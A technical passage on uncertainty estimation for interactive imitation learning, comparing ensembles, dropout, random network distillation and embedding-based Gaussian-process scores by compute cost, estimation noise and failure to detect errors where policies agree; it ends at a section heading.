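A forward pass calculates one action from a state. Training takes far more computation because it goes through every example many times, and each time takes about as much computation as three forward passes. With 2,000 examples and 100 repetitions, one training run is equivalent to about 600,000 forward passes. The total is then about 30 million for the ensemble and about 6 million for dropout, although dropout needs five times as many passes for scoring. The ensemble would need less computation only if a training run were equivalent to fewer than 5,000 forward passes, which is hardly realistic.

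In the HalfCheetah experiments by Menda and colleagues, training the ensemble took far more computation than using it to score a run. In the last round, each of the five networks went through up to 800 labelled states 2,000 times, or up to 1.6 million examples per network. Scoring a 100-step run with all five took 500 forward passes.

Dropout can lose much of this advantage if its single network takes longer to train than each ensemble member. On the test curve described earlier, ten ensemble members together needed only a quarter more training than one dropout network.

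Memory also matters for large robot policies. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested models with 550 million to 6 billion weights in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. At two bytes per weight, each extra copy of the largest model takes 12 gigabytes.

### What batching and shared layers save

A graphics processor can handle many inputs at once, so a program can compute 25 dropout passes by putting 25 copies of the camera image into one batch and applying a different mask to each. The batch requires the same amount of arithmetic as 25 separate passes, but it may take little longer than a single image, because one image leaves most of the processor idle. Batching helps most during a run, when states arrive one at a time. After a run, 1,000 recorded states already fill the processor, leaving less idle capacity. Ensemble members are harder to combine in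 one batch because they have different weights, but they can run on separate processors.

Dropout passes can also share computation. The race-track network of Haridas and colleagues had dropout only in its last, fully connected layers. The image-processing layers before them give the same output in every pass, so a program needs to run them only once per state. If those earlier layers account for 90 per cent of the computation, 25 passes take as much computation as 0.9 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.4 ordinary passes. But the variance then cannot reflect uncertainty in the shared layers. If those layers turn an unfamiliar image into familiar-looking features, the variance will be as low as for a familiar image.

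### How noisy a variance from a few draws is

The variance of five actions is only an estimate of the variance that an unlimited number of members would have. If the actions are roughly Gaussian, the sum of their squared deviations, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This has a mean of M − 1 and a standard deviation of √(2(M − 1)), so

relative error of the variance = √(2/(M − 1))

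For dropout, N replaces M. The table gives this error and the chance that two states are ranked in the wrong order when one's true variance is two, four or ten times the other's. The errors in the two states are assumed to be independent.

| Members or passes | Relative error | Wrong order at 2× | Wrong order at 4× | Wrong order at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 26% | 10% | 2% |
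| 10 | 0.47 | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.29 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many draws. Going from 5 members to 25 makes a large difference for states with similar variances, but almost none for states with very different variances. In the earlier steering example, the variance on the verge was 1,100 times the variance on the straight road. With a true ratio that large, an ensemble of two would rank the two states in the wrong order about 2 per cent of the time, and an ensemble of five about once in 400,000 times.

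Selecting the top fraction of states is harder than comparing two, because many ordinary states compete with a few disputed ones. Suppose a run contains 100 disputed states with a true variance of 0.04 and 900 ordinary states with 0.01, and the expert can label 100. Random selection would find 10 of the disputed states on average, while selection by estimated variance would find about 37 with two draws, 64 with five and 98 with 25. Even a very noisy score is therefore much better than none, provided the states with high true variance are the right ones to label.

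Small ensembles do better than these figures suggest when an action has several components, because averaging the components' variances reduces the noise. With d independent components of equal variance, the relative error falls to √(2/(d(M − 1))). For HalfCheetah's six joints, five members would then have an error of 0.29, the same as 25 members steering a car, which has a single component. The joints don't move independently, so the actual gain is smaller.

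The other is that the same members score every state, so errors in the scores can cancel when the states are ranked. In the linear model from earlier, the members differ only in their second weight. Each member's deviation from the average is twice as large at (1, 6) as at (1, 3), so the estimated variance is four times as large, whichever members the engineer trained. Two members are enough to rank these states correctly. A dropout score can have the same property if the program uses the same N masks for every state.

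Reusing dropout masks also matters when the variance estimate decides when to hand control to the expert. Suppose the threshold is three times the true variance of an ordinary state. With five fresh dropout passes at every step, the estimate exceeds the threshold by chance in 1.7 per cent of steps. At 30 steps a second, that means an unnecessary call to the expert about every two seconds. An ensemble's members stay the same until the next retraining, so its errors don't change from step to step in this way and may cause one long false alarm instead of many short ones.

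A threshold also has to change with the number of ensemble members, M. The usual formula for variance divides by M, so its average is (M − 1)/M times the true variance, or 80 per cent with five members and 90 per cent with ten. Going from five members to ten raises the average score in every state by an eighth. This doesn't change how the states rank, but more of them will exceed a fixed threshold.

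More ensemble members or dropout passes cannot correct a bias in what the program samples. In the linear example, the ensemble variance at (2, 0), which is farther from the lane centre than any demonstration, would still be zero with a thousand members. More dropout passes there would only bring the variance estimate closer to 0.09, even after the expert had labelled the state.

### How many members experiments have needed

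Few experiments have varied ensemble size. Menda and colleagues used ten networks for the pendulum and five for HalfCheetah, to shorten the simulations. They expected larger ensembles to measure uncertainty more accurately but did not test this. Haridas and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 10 and 25 dropout passes in their race-track experiment.

Biré and colleagues tried two, three and five members when they tuned EnsembleDAgger as a baseline. They selected five for a racing game and HalfCheetah, and three for a maze task. They tuned the thresholds at the same time, so the choice of three doesn't prove that five would have been worse. The HalfCheetah result is hard to interpret because they also selected a variance threshold of zero. Under their published rule, that threshold would leave the expert in control all the time, yet they report 1,452 takeovers.

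Römer and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using SmolVLA, a vision-language-action policy with 550 million weights. SmolVLA turns random noise into a sequence of movements in ten steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which is the direction and distance to shift the sequence. Their score, velocity-field disagreement, measures how much the velocities computed by different policies at the same intermediate point differ. They used it to predict whether a real robot arm would fail with unfamiliar objects in the background.

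To save time, they compared the policies at fewer steps and for fewer random starting sequences. They also replaced the second policy with a copy of the first whose weights they had altered with random noise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Policies compared | Steps compared | Starting sequences | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
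|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One, plus a disturbed copy | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

Going from two policies to four improved accuracy by 5 points and nearly tripled the added time. The advantage of four policies is uncertain because the test had only 152 runs, so 5 points is about eight runs. The published error margins of 0 to 2 points only reflect different choices of the runs used to set the threshold. Batching saved time, since eight starting sequences took only about one and a half times as long as one.

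Whether 251 milliseconds is too long depends on the robot. The arm carried out 15 movements from each sequence, at 15 movements a second, so it needed a new sequence only once a second. A car that takes 30 control steps a second has 33 milliseconds per step, which is barely enough to compute the fastest two-policy score, not counting the time needed to control the car.

With just two members, Römer and colleagues also chose better demonstrations than random selection did for all four policies they tested in simulation. By the formula above, the variance of a single number from two members has an error of 141 per cent. But SmolVLA outputs a sequence of 50 movements with seven numbers each, and the score averages over all of these numbers as well as over steps and starting sequences. To choose tasks, they then averaged the scores of all the starting situations in each task. This averaging should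 remove much of the noise, but it would not remove mistakes that the two policies share.

Computing time also limits the evidence. Römer and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU hours in total, but most of their results still come from three training seeds and two-member ensembles.

### Sharing most of the network

Training ensemble members from the same pretrained weights takes less compute than training separate policies, because the part of training that needs the most compute isn't repeated. Römer and colleagues took one pretrained policy and trained copies of it further, each on the same data in a different random order. In the linear model, members with the same starting weights would not disagree once they fitted the data, so the disagreement must come from the order of training and the nonlinear parts of the network. The disagreement was still informative, with a rank correlation of 0.71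 between SmolVLA's disagreement and its failure rate across ten tasks.

Other methods keep most of the weights common to all members for good. They differ in which of the costs they reduce:

| Method | Training per round | Memory | Work to score one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | M networks | M networks | M full passes |
| BatchEnsemble | one shared network with M small sets of weights | little more than one network | M full passes |
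| Adapters | M small sets of weights | little more than one network | M full passes |
| Last layers only | one network and M last layers | little more than one network | one full pass and M last layers |
| Dropout | one network | one network | N passes from the first dropout layer |

BatchEnsemble (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) gives each member two lists of numbers per layer, which rescale the rows and columns of a weight matrix that all members share. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but an extra member adds only 2,000 numbers. Haridas and colleagues mention BatchEnsemble as a way to reduce the resources that ensembles need, but use dropout in their experiments.

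An adapter is a small addition to a pretrained network, usually the product of two narrow matrices for each layer. For the same layer, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 weights. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several ways to estimate uncertainty from low-rank adapters, but notes that these methods have received little attention for robot policies with continuous actions. Adapters change layers throughout the network, so each ensemble member still has to process the whole image.

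An ensemble of last layers avoids this, because all members use the same features. But if the last layers are linear, the formula for linear ensembles applies to the features. With 512 features, 512 labelled states with linearly independent feature vectors span the whole feature space. Members trained to the best fit then agree everywhere, even in states unlike any demonstration. Resampling the data would make their predictions differ, as long as no single linear rule fits all the labels. Random fixed networks like those Osband and colleagues used would also make them differ.

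### Random network distillation

RND-DAgger, by Biré and colleagues, replaces the ensemble with two small networks that never produce an action. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on the labelled states to reproduce the first one's output. The score for a new state is the squared distance between the two outputs, which should be small in states similar to the labelled ones and larger elsewhere.

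In a linear model, this distance measures the same thing as ensemble disagreement. Training makes the two networks agree within the span of the labelled states, so they can differ only on the part of a new state outside that span. Each output works like a pair of ensemble members. With 24 independent outputs, the relative error of the score is 0.29, the same as with 25 ensemble members, but adding an output requires almost no extra computation.

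During a run, the expert takes over when the score exceeds a threshold and keeps control until it has stayed below the threshold for a minimum number of steps. Biré and colleagues set this minimum to 30 steps on the race track and 5 in the other two tasks. They ran each method eight times with a program as the expert, and also gave EnsembleDAgger a minimum takeover time:

| Method | Race track: success | Race track: takeovers | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: takeovers | Maze: success | Maze: takeovers |
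|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 2,489 | 1,452 | 62.6% | 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum time | 93.5% | 77 | 2,502 | 315 | 70.7% | 2,034 |
| RND-DAgger without minimum time | – | – | 2,432 | 1,985 | – | – |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 71.7% | 1,214 |

RND-DAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger on the first two tasks and better in the maze. It also had fewer takeovers, but this seems to be mainly because it keeps the expert in control for a minimum time. RND-DAgger caused more takeovers than EnsembleDAgger on HalfCheetah when the minimum time was removed. When EnsembleDAgger used a minimum time too, it had fewer takeovers than RND-DAgger on two of the three tasks, although on the race track this was because the expert hardly ever gave control back.

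RND-DAgger also took less of the expert's time in total, at 27 minutes in the maze compared with 80 for EnsembleDAgger with a minimum time. But Biré and colleagues' version of EnsembleDAgger also checked the discrepancy, which takes an expert action at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that random network distillation uses the expert's time better than an ensemble's variance alone. They published no computing times, so the saving in computation is inferred from the size of the networks.

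The score measures how unfamiliar the input is, even if the unfamiliar part has nothing to do with the action. Ensemble disagreement need not share this weakness. Biré and colleagues used positions, speeds and distance sensors as inputs, and expect camera images with random or distracting content to be harder. Römer and colleagues tested random network distillation as a failure detector, and it raised an alarm in 46 per cent of successful runs, compared with 19 per cent for disagreement between two policies. Both figures are averages over two simulated settings and the real arm.

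### The measured cost on a vision-language-action policy

Keller and colleagues measured how much computing time a second SmolVLA policy adds, and compared it with a score that needs only one. Their score uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the policy represents its inputs internally. A program stores the embeddings of the demonstrated situations and calculates the variance of a Gaussian process at a new one:

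variance = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here k contains the similarity of the new embedding to each stored one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K contains the similarities among the stored embeddings. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With one stored embedding and λ = 0.001, the variance is 0.001 at that embedding, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and almost 1 far away. Computing this variance requires no expert actions and no training. Unlike dropout variance, it always falls in a situation once the expert has demonstrated that situation and the program has stored its embedding.

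They tested two versions, one using embeddings from the vision-language part of the policy and one using embeddings from the part that generates movements. They compared these with velocity-field disagreement and with a second ensemble score, which measures the spread of the two policies' final movements. In each of 15 rounds, the learner requested five demonstrations. The times are in minutes on one graphics processor:

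| Score | Policies | Added time per round | Scoring 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 43.8 | 38.8 |
| Spread of final movements | 2 | 44.6 | 13.8 |
| Variance from movement embeddings | 1 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Variance from vision-language embeddings | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Of the 43.8 minutes, training the second policy took 34.8 and scoring took 9.0. The second policy also needed about four hours of training before the first round. Over 15 rounds, velocity-field disagreement took about 15 hours and the fastest score took about 15 minutes. The two scores were about equally good at selecting demonstrations.

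Total computing time falls by a smaller factor than this ratio, from about 81 minutes a round to 38, because the main policy takes about 37 minutes to train in each round whichever score the engineer uses. Fifteen hours of computing for 75 demonstrations is 12 minutes per demonstration, which may be little if a person has to set up a robot and steer it through a long task. With a second processor, both policies can train at the same time, so the expert need not wait longer. Keller and colleagues expect the absolute time saved to grow with larger policies.

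In a test on 500 situations, scoring took 4.7 seconds per situation with velocity-field disagreement and 0.1 seconds with the vision-language embeddings. The 4.7 seconds is for the full calculation, which follows both policies through all ten steps. The reduced versions that Römer and colleagues ran during a task added less than a tenth of a second with two policies. They used a newer graphics card, so the times are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how thoroughly the program compares the policies.

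For the single-policy score, the time needed to solve the equation exactly grows with the cube of the number of stored embeddings. Keller and colleagues stored about 1,500 starting situations, for which this took well under a second. To score states during a run, they stored every tenth frame of the demonstrations, or about 10,000 embeddings. That requires about 300 times as much arithmetic, which was still practical. Ten DAgger rounds with 1,000 labels each would reach the same size, and an engineer would need an approximation for anything larger.

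### Dropout on large robot policies

Dropout seems an obvious way to avoid a second policy, and recent work in neighbouring fields uses it for that reason. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used five dropout passes, chosen for simplicity, to find situations where simulated drivers were uncertain during training. *When to ASK* (2026), on agents that learn from rewards and consult a language model when in doubt, describes dropout as a lightweight alternative to an ensemble. Both choices rest on convenience and low computation, so they provide little evidence about whether dropout variance finds the right states.

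*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that many pretrained robot policies were trained without dropout, which limits its direct use afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument doesn't apply to such a network, and switching off units it has always relied on may damage its output. Neither Römer and colleagues nor Keller and colleagues included dropout in their comparisons.

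The closest test compared a copy of the policy with disturbed weights to a second trained policy. Under the same reduced settings, the disturbed copy was only 2 points less accurate at predicting failures. Like dropout, it measures how sensitive one network is to random disruption, and it needs no extra training. But Römer and colleagues used it only to detect failures, not to choose which states the expert should label, and the score might not fall in a state after the expert labels it.

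## When the policies agree on a wrong action

DADAgger discards the recorded states with the lowest variance, and EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule lets the learner keep control where the ensemble members predict similar actions. Both rules are safe only if the agreed action is usually right. A strict version of this assumption can be proved, but under conditions that real ensembles and dropout networks only partly meet.

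### When a label is redundant

Suppose a learner has a list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Each label eliminates the candidates that contradict it. If all the remaining candidates choose the same action in a new state, the expert must choose it too, because the expert's policy is one of them. The learner would therefore learn nothing from a label there.

Human labels contain errors, so a single contradicting label shouldn't eliminate a candidate. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the argument that allows for noise. In the simplest case, the expert chooses between left and right. Under candidate f, the expert answers "right" in state x with probability (1 + f(x))/2, where f(x) is between −1 and 1. The learner goes right if its current estimate g(x) is positive.

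Their algorithm considers every candidate whose predictions stay close to the learner's in the states already labelled. It finds the largest difference in x between any of these candidates and g(x). If we call this difference Δ(x), the learner queries the expert when

|g(x)| ≤ Δ(x)

If g(x) is 0.6 and Δ(x) is 0.4, the remaining candidates all lie between 0.2 and 1 and favour going right, so the learner skips the query. If Δ(x) is 0.7, some candidate may favour left, so the learner queries the expert. The definition of "close" is loose enough to keep the expert's true function among the candidates with high probability, so in a skipped state the learner takes the action that the expert would choose most often.

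This rule needs few labels if the expert has a fairly clear preference between actions. Suppose there are B candidates, and the expert always favours one action over the other by a probability gap of at least ε. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the learner makes at most (ln B)/ε more mistakes than the best policy, and at most E × (ln B)/ε² queries. E is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which each state's label could still be uncertain given the labels of all the earlier ones. For linear policies, E is about the number of features.

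No rule for choosing queries can always keep both queries and mistakes low. Sekhari and colleagues describe a set of candidates for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries in T states makes at least √T extra mistakes with some expert. With 10,000 states, an algorithm that makes fewer than 100 queries would make at least 100 extra mistakes with some expert.

They acknowledge that checking every candidate is intractable for policies much more complex than linear ones. To test the idea on a cart that balances a pole, they trained a second network for each new state to differ as much as possible from the learner in that state while matching it in the labelled ones. This was feasible because each network had only four hidden units. The learner improved more slowly than with DAgger but needed far fewer queries.

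### What a small ensemble leaves out

An ensemble replaces the search through all candidates with a sample of M. This would lose surprisingly little if the sample were fair. Imagine that the expert's policy is also a random draw from the candidates that fit the data, so that the expert is like a sixth member of a five-member ensemble. If a share p of the candidates choose the less popular of two actions in some state, the chance that all five members agree and the expert differs is

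p(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − p)p⁵

This is never more than 6.7 per cent, whatever p is. The maximum is 3.5 per cent for ten members and 1.4 per cent for 25. A few per cent of states can still be too many in a long run, but the engineer could reduce the risk as far as necessary by adding members.

Real ensembles are not fair samples of this kind, because training takes each member to a solution near its starting weights, and the expert's policy may not be a typical solution or even a possible one. In the earlier lane example, where the only demonstration was one unit from the centre, all the linear members agreed on −1.0 at two units. If the expert's policy is also linear, −1.0 is correct and a label there is redundant, but if the expert's steering is nonlinear, even searching every linear candidate, as Sekhari and colleagues do, would not reveal the error.

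The expert may also use information that the learner never receives. Suppose a driver can see a traffic light outside the camera's view. The light was green in 90 per cent of the demonstrations at this junction, and the camera image is the same whether the light is green or red. With enough data, all the members learn to drive on, and agree just as closely when the light is red. Sekhari and colleagues' guarantee allows this, because it compares the learner with the expert's most common action for each input. By that standard, a learner that runs every red light at the junction makes no extra mistakes. When actions are continuous, the members may instead agree on an average of two valid actions.

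### How separately trained policies come to share an error

One reason policies can agree on a wrong action is that they share training data. Ensemble members trained on resampled demonstrations of a straight road may still all steer straight in a bend.

Members can also rely on the same misleading feature. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) mentions causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a correlation that no longer holds once the policy is in control. For example, suppose every sharp bend in the demonstrations has a big warning sign, and the expert always brakes fully, an action of −1. A linear policy receives two features, 3 for the sign and 1 for the bend, so the demonstrated state is (3, 1).

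Starting from small random weights, gradient descent puts most of the weight on the sign because it is the larger feature. The weights average −0.3 for the sign and −0.1 for the bend. At a bend without a sign, the members therefore brake at about −0.1, a tenth of what is needed. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the members' actions at this bend is 0.009, while the squared error of their average action is 0.81. The nonzero variance would rank this state above familiar ones, but the expert would first label the earlier example of the car at an angle to the road, where the variance was 0.09.

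Agreement is even less informative when all members start from the same weights. Linear members with the same initial weights and data never disagree, as the earlier formula implies. Neural networks that start from one pretrained model can still end up different, but it is hard to predict how much they will differ on states far from the training data.

Finally, a network may give a new input the same internal features as a familiar one. If every demonstration took place on dry asphalt, training never penalises a network for treating ice as asphalt. Ensemble members that share these features then agree as closely on ice as on a dry road. Researchers call this feature collapse, and Keller and colleagues note that it can also make scores like theirs unreliable, since those scores measure distances between the features of a single policy. Completely separate networks are less prone to this problem,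 but they can all lose the same distinction if the demonstrations never require it.

### Ensembles fine-tuned from one model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested what happens when ensemble members start from the same pretrained model. Their networks predicted which of two summaries a person would prefer. The problem resembles imitation learning in that people can label only some of the pairs. Each member started as a copy of a language model with 417 million weights, was given a new random final layer, and trained on a different random half of the labelled pairs.

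For each query, the system drew 16 pairs at random and requested a label for the one on which the ensemble members differed most. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Over five random seeds, the resulting predictions were not significantly more accurate than those from randomly chosen labels. Choosing the pair with the least confident prediction didn't help either.

The obvious explanations are that the variance was a poor guide to error or that all pairs were about equally useful. To check the first, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data, which this model had labelled, and compared the variance for each pair with the size of the error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42.

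The small improvement suggests that sampling noise was not the main problem. By the formula in the previous section, the relative error of a variance estimate falls from 100 per cent with three members to 22 per cent with 42. If noise had been hiding a good score, the correlation should have risen much more. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one language model. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training ensembles from several language models. They add that random choice may be especially hard to beat on this task, and that in earlier research a similar score saved labels in about three quarters of simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

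Keller and colleagues repeated Römer and colleagues' comparison of disagreement and failure in robot policies across ten tasks, and got a rank correlation of 0.75. But counting the demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82, so the disagreement score may have done little more than separate tasks with demonstrations from those without.

Within a task, the same disagreement score predicted failure barely better than guessing. After ten rounds of new demonstrations, a failed starting situation had more disagreement than a successful one about 55 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Randomness also limited how well any score could predict failure, because 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting situation. A good correlation across tasks is therefore weak evidence that the policies are right in the particular states where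 they agree, although the result doesn't show that most failures involved agreement on a wrong action.

### Dropout between two groups of demonstrations

Dropout passes have more in common than ensemble members, since they all use one set of trained weights. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a consequence of this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, then

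dropout variance at x = Σ vᵢ × hᵢ(x)² + a constant

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the variance that dropout causes in the weight from that unit to the action. Each hᵢ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex, and a sum of such squares is convex too. At any state on the line between two others, the variance is therefore no higher than a straight line joining its values at those two states.

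Suppose the expert has demonstrated how to drive round a bend at 20 and at 80 kilometres an hour, and the dropout variances at those speeds are 0.01 and 0.02. At 50 kilometres an hour, the variance is at most 0.015, even without a demonstration at that speed. More training at the two demonstrated speeds may lower this upper bound. If the learner is wrong at 50 kilometres an hour, the variance cannot be used to detect the error.

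Foong and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 50 hidden units trained on two separate clusters of points. Two reference methods that closely approximate the exact Bayesian answer gave much higher uncertainty midway between the clusters than near them. The dropout network's uncertainty was no higher midway than near the data.

With two hidden layers, dropout can in principle produce almost any pattern of variance, but training may not find the right one. Foong and colleagues report that similar overconfidence can persist in deeper networks. In an active learning test on real data, the benefits of exact Bayesian inference disappeared when they used dropout instead. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better result with three hidden layers. Its networks were clearly more uncertain between clusters, though still less so than a reference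 method. Those networks had independent Gaussian noise on every weight, so the result may not apply to dropout.

### A car that leaves the track with a low score

Petrazzini and Antonelo studied a method that uses disagreement to set a reward instead of to decide when to call the expert. Five policies first train on resampled demonstrations. A learner then practises driving in the Car Racing simulator and receives +1 when a disagreement score is below the 98th percentile of the scores in the demonstrations and −1 when it is above. The method assumes that a low score means the learner is still in states similar to those in the demonstrations.

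One type of learner drew its actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps every command within the valid range. During its first 1,000 steps of practice, the score often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track, so the learner received +1 almost always. If the same threshold had controlled queries, the expert would rarely have been asked for labels while the car was driving off the road.

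The low scores don't prove that the five policies agreed, because the score also depends on the learner's own action. For steering alone, it equals the variance of the policies' steering angles times the square of the learner's angle. A variance of 0.22 gives a score of 0.22 if the learner steers at 1, but only 0.0022 if it steers at 0.1. The other type of learner drew its actions from a Gaussian distribution and often proposed values outside the valid range, which inflated its scores. Plotting the policies' variance alone would have shown how much of the difference in scores came from agreement.

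It is also unclear how much harm the uninformative reward did. With 20 demonstrations, the Beta learners' average points per run fell from 758 to 241 on one set of demonstrations and from 794 to 267 on another. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute this decline to the nearly constant reward. But the Gaussian learners' reward varied more, and their results also fell, from bests of 802 and 720 to 218 and 240. Larger ensembles did not prevent the decline. Each configuration had only one main training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

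### How an unlabelled error survives

When an algorithm uses disagreement to choose labels, a shared error can persist from round to round:

1. The learner reaches a state and takes the wrong action.
2. The ensemble members agree on that action, so the state gets a low score.
3. The expert labels other states.
4. Retraining leaves the wrong action in place, because the new labels contain no information about it.
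5. The next run reaches the same state again.

Haridas and colleagues warn that DADAgger can get trapped in a cycle where its predictions agree on a wrong action, so the expert isn't asked to correct it. Plain DAgger doesn't have this problem, because the expert labels every visited state. They report that they occasionally saw confident predictions that were wrong. In their experiment that started without data, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures, which they see as a possible sign of the cycle. They stress that the predictors must be reasonably independent, but they used dropout passes through one network.

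The 30 failures may instead have happened because the learner gained only about 15 labels per round and needed many rounds to learn a difficult bend. Low variance in the frames just before each failure would mean that the expert was not labelling them and the cycle was probably responsible, while high variance would mean that the expert was labelling them and the learner needed more data. Haridas and colleagues don't report these variances. The learner did eventually drive the track after these failures.

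The cycle can break by accident. A label from a similar state may correct the action, or the mistake may lead the car onto the verge, where the members disagree. The expert's label there teaches the learner to recover, but not to avoid the mistake. Selecting a fixed fraction of states also helps, because a state with fairly low variance can still rank in the top tenth once the members agree more closely on the others.

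A fixed threshold for handing over control offers less protection. If the policies agree on an action that crashes the car immediately, the disagreement score may not rise in time for the expert to take over. This is a good reason to combine disagreement with a signal that doesn't depend on it, such as ThriftyDAgger's risk score or the judgment of the human driver watching the car in HG-DAgger.

### Making the members differ

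More varied starting weights can expose errors that come from a common starting point. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. For a robot policy, this would mean repeating the most compute-intensive part of training for every member. Increasing the spread of random starting weights takes less compute, but in the linear model it doesn't change the ranking of states. It also makes the learner's actions more erratic in unfamiliar states, because the learner is usually one of the members.

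The fixed random networks of Osband and colleagues handle uniform data better, because they keep the members' predictions different even when all the demonstrations show the same action. They must be nonlinear to help in the lane example. If each member's fixed network is linear, training that cancels its effect at one unit from the lane centre also cancels it at two units. A nonlinear network generally leaves a difference between members at two units. The fixed networks should also receive the raw input, because they cannot distinguish ice from asphalt if an earlier layer has removed the difference.

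Neither approach helps with the hidden traffic light, because the image at the junction is familiar and every member has plenty of data for it. The learner needs a camera with the light in view. Greater variety among the members can also waste labels, because they may start to disagree in unfamiliar states where their original action was correct. An engineer who makes the members differ therefore still needs a way to check the states where they agree.

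### Auditing the states that policies agree on

The most direct check is to spend part of the label budget on randomly chosen low-variance states. The choice doesn't depend on how the members differ, so it can uncover a shared error whatever its cause. If a share w of these states have a wrong action, the chance that n random labels reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

With w at 2 per cent, 150 labels find at least one error with a probability of 95 per cent. The number of labels needed for the same probability rises quickly as errors become rarer:

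| Share of low-variance states with a wrong action | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an expert audits 150 randomly chosen states and every label matches the learner's action, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the learner's error rate is below about 2 per cent.

Even a low error rate among the states where the policies agree can matter, because most states have low variance. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 states, the 100 most disputed contain 30 errors and the other 900 contain 18, or 2 per cent. An expert who labels only the disputed states would miss more than a third of the errors. But the expert would have to label about 50 of the other states to find one error, compared with about three of the disputed ones. Disputed states are therefore the better use of labels for repairing errors, and the audit is mainly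 useful for measuring how many errors remain where the policies agree.

A modest share of the labeling budget is therefore enough for the audit. If the expert labels 100 states per round and 15 are chosen at random, the audit reaches 150 labels in ten rounds. The learner changes between rounds, so the result is an average over ten different policies. Losing 15 disputed states per round may do little harm if many of the 100 are nearly identical and come from the same bend. When the audit finds an error, the engineer can request labels for the surrounding frames, where the learner is probably wrong too.

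The calculation is valid only if the labels are independent, but neighbouring frames often share the same error, so drawing the 150 states from many runs is much more informative than drawing them all from one. The engineer also has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as an error. Human labels are not always accurate, and if the expert's labels miss the correct action by more than this limit in 2 per cent of states, about half the errors the audit reports will be false. Asking the expert to label the suspicious states a second time would remove many of these false errors and take only a few extra labels.

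## When several actions are right or the expert is inconsistent

Policies may disagree because the expert is inconsistent rather than because data is missing. The standard way to tell these causes apart is to separate the variance due to each.

### Splitting the variance

In a deep ensemble, where each member m predicts an average action μₘ and a variance σₘ² around it, the split is

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

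The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second, the disagreement between members, is the epistemic part. The table shows two states with the same total:

| State | Members' average actions | Average predicted variance | Variance of the averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough road, often demonstrated | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |
| Junction, rarely demonstrated | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.100 |

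On the rough road, the ensemble members agree on the average steering angle and predict that the expert's steering will vary around it. At the junction, they predict little variation in the expert's steering but disagree on the average angle. The learner should choose states by how much the predicted averages vary across members, so it should ask the expert to label the junction first.

Depeweg and colleagues justify this choice by showing that the information a label is expected to give about the weights equals the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty when measured as entropy. If the predictions are Gaussian, the formula from the discussion of batches gives 0.001 bits for a label on the rough road and 1.8 bits for one at the junction. If the expert's actions at the junction were noisier, with a variance of 0.1, a label there would give only 0.5 bits for the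 same disagreement.

They tested this on three artificial problems, with 150 rounds of labelling and five repetitions, choosing points by either the epistemic part of the uncertainty or the total. Choosing by the epistemic part gave better predictions on a curve whose noise varied from place to place (a test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated system with irregular noise (1.18 against 0.57). On the third problem, where each point had two likely answers, both methods did about equally well because both kinds of uncertainty were highest where data were scarce.

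The split does not change the ranking if the noise is the same in every state, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) assumes in its experiments. That assumption may be reasonable for sensor noise, but not for a road where only some obstacles can be passed on either side.

### The obstacle with two ways round

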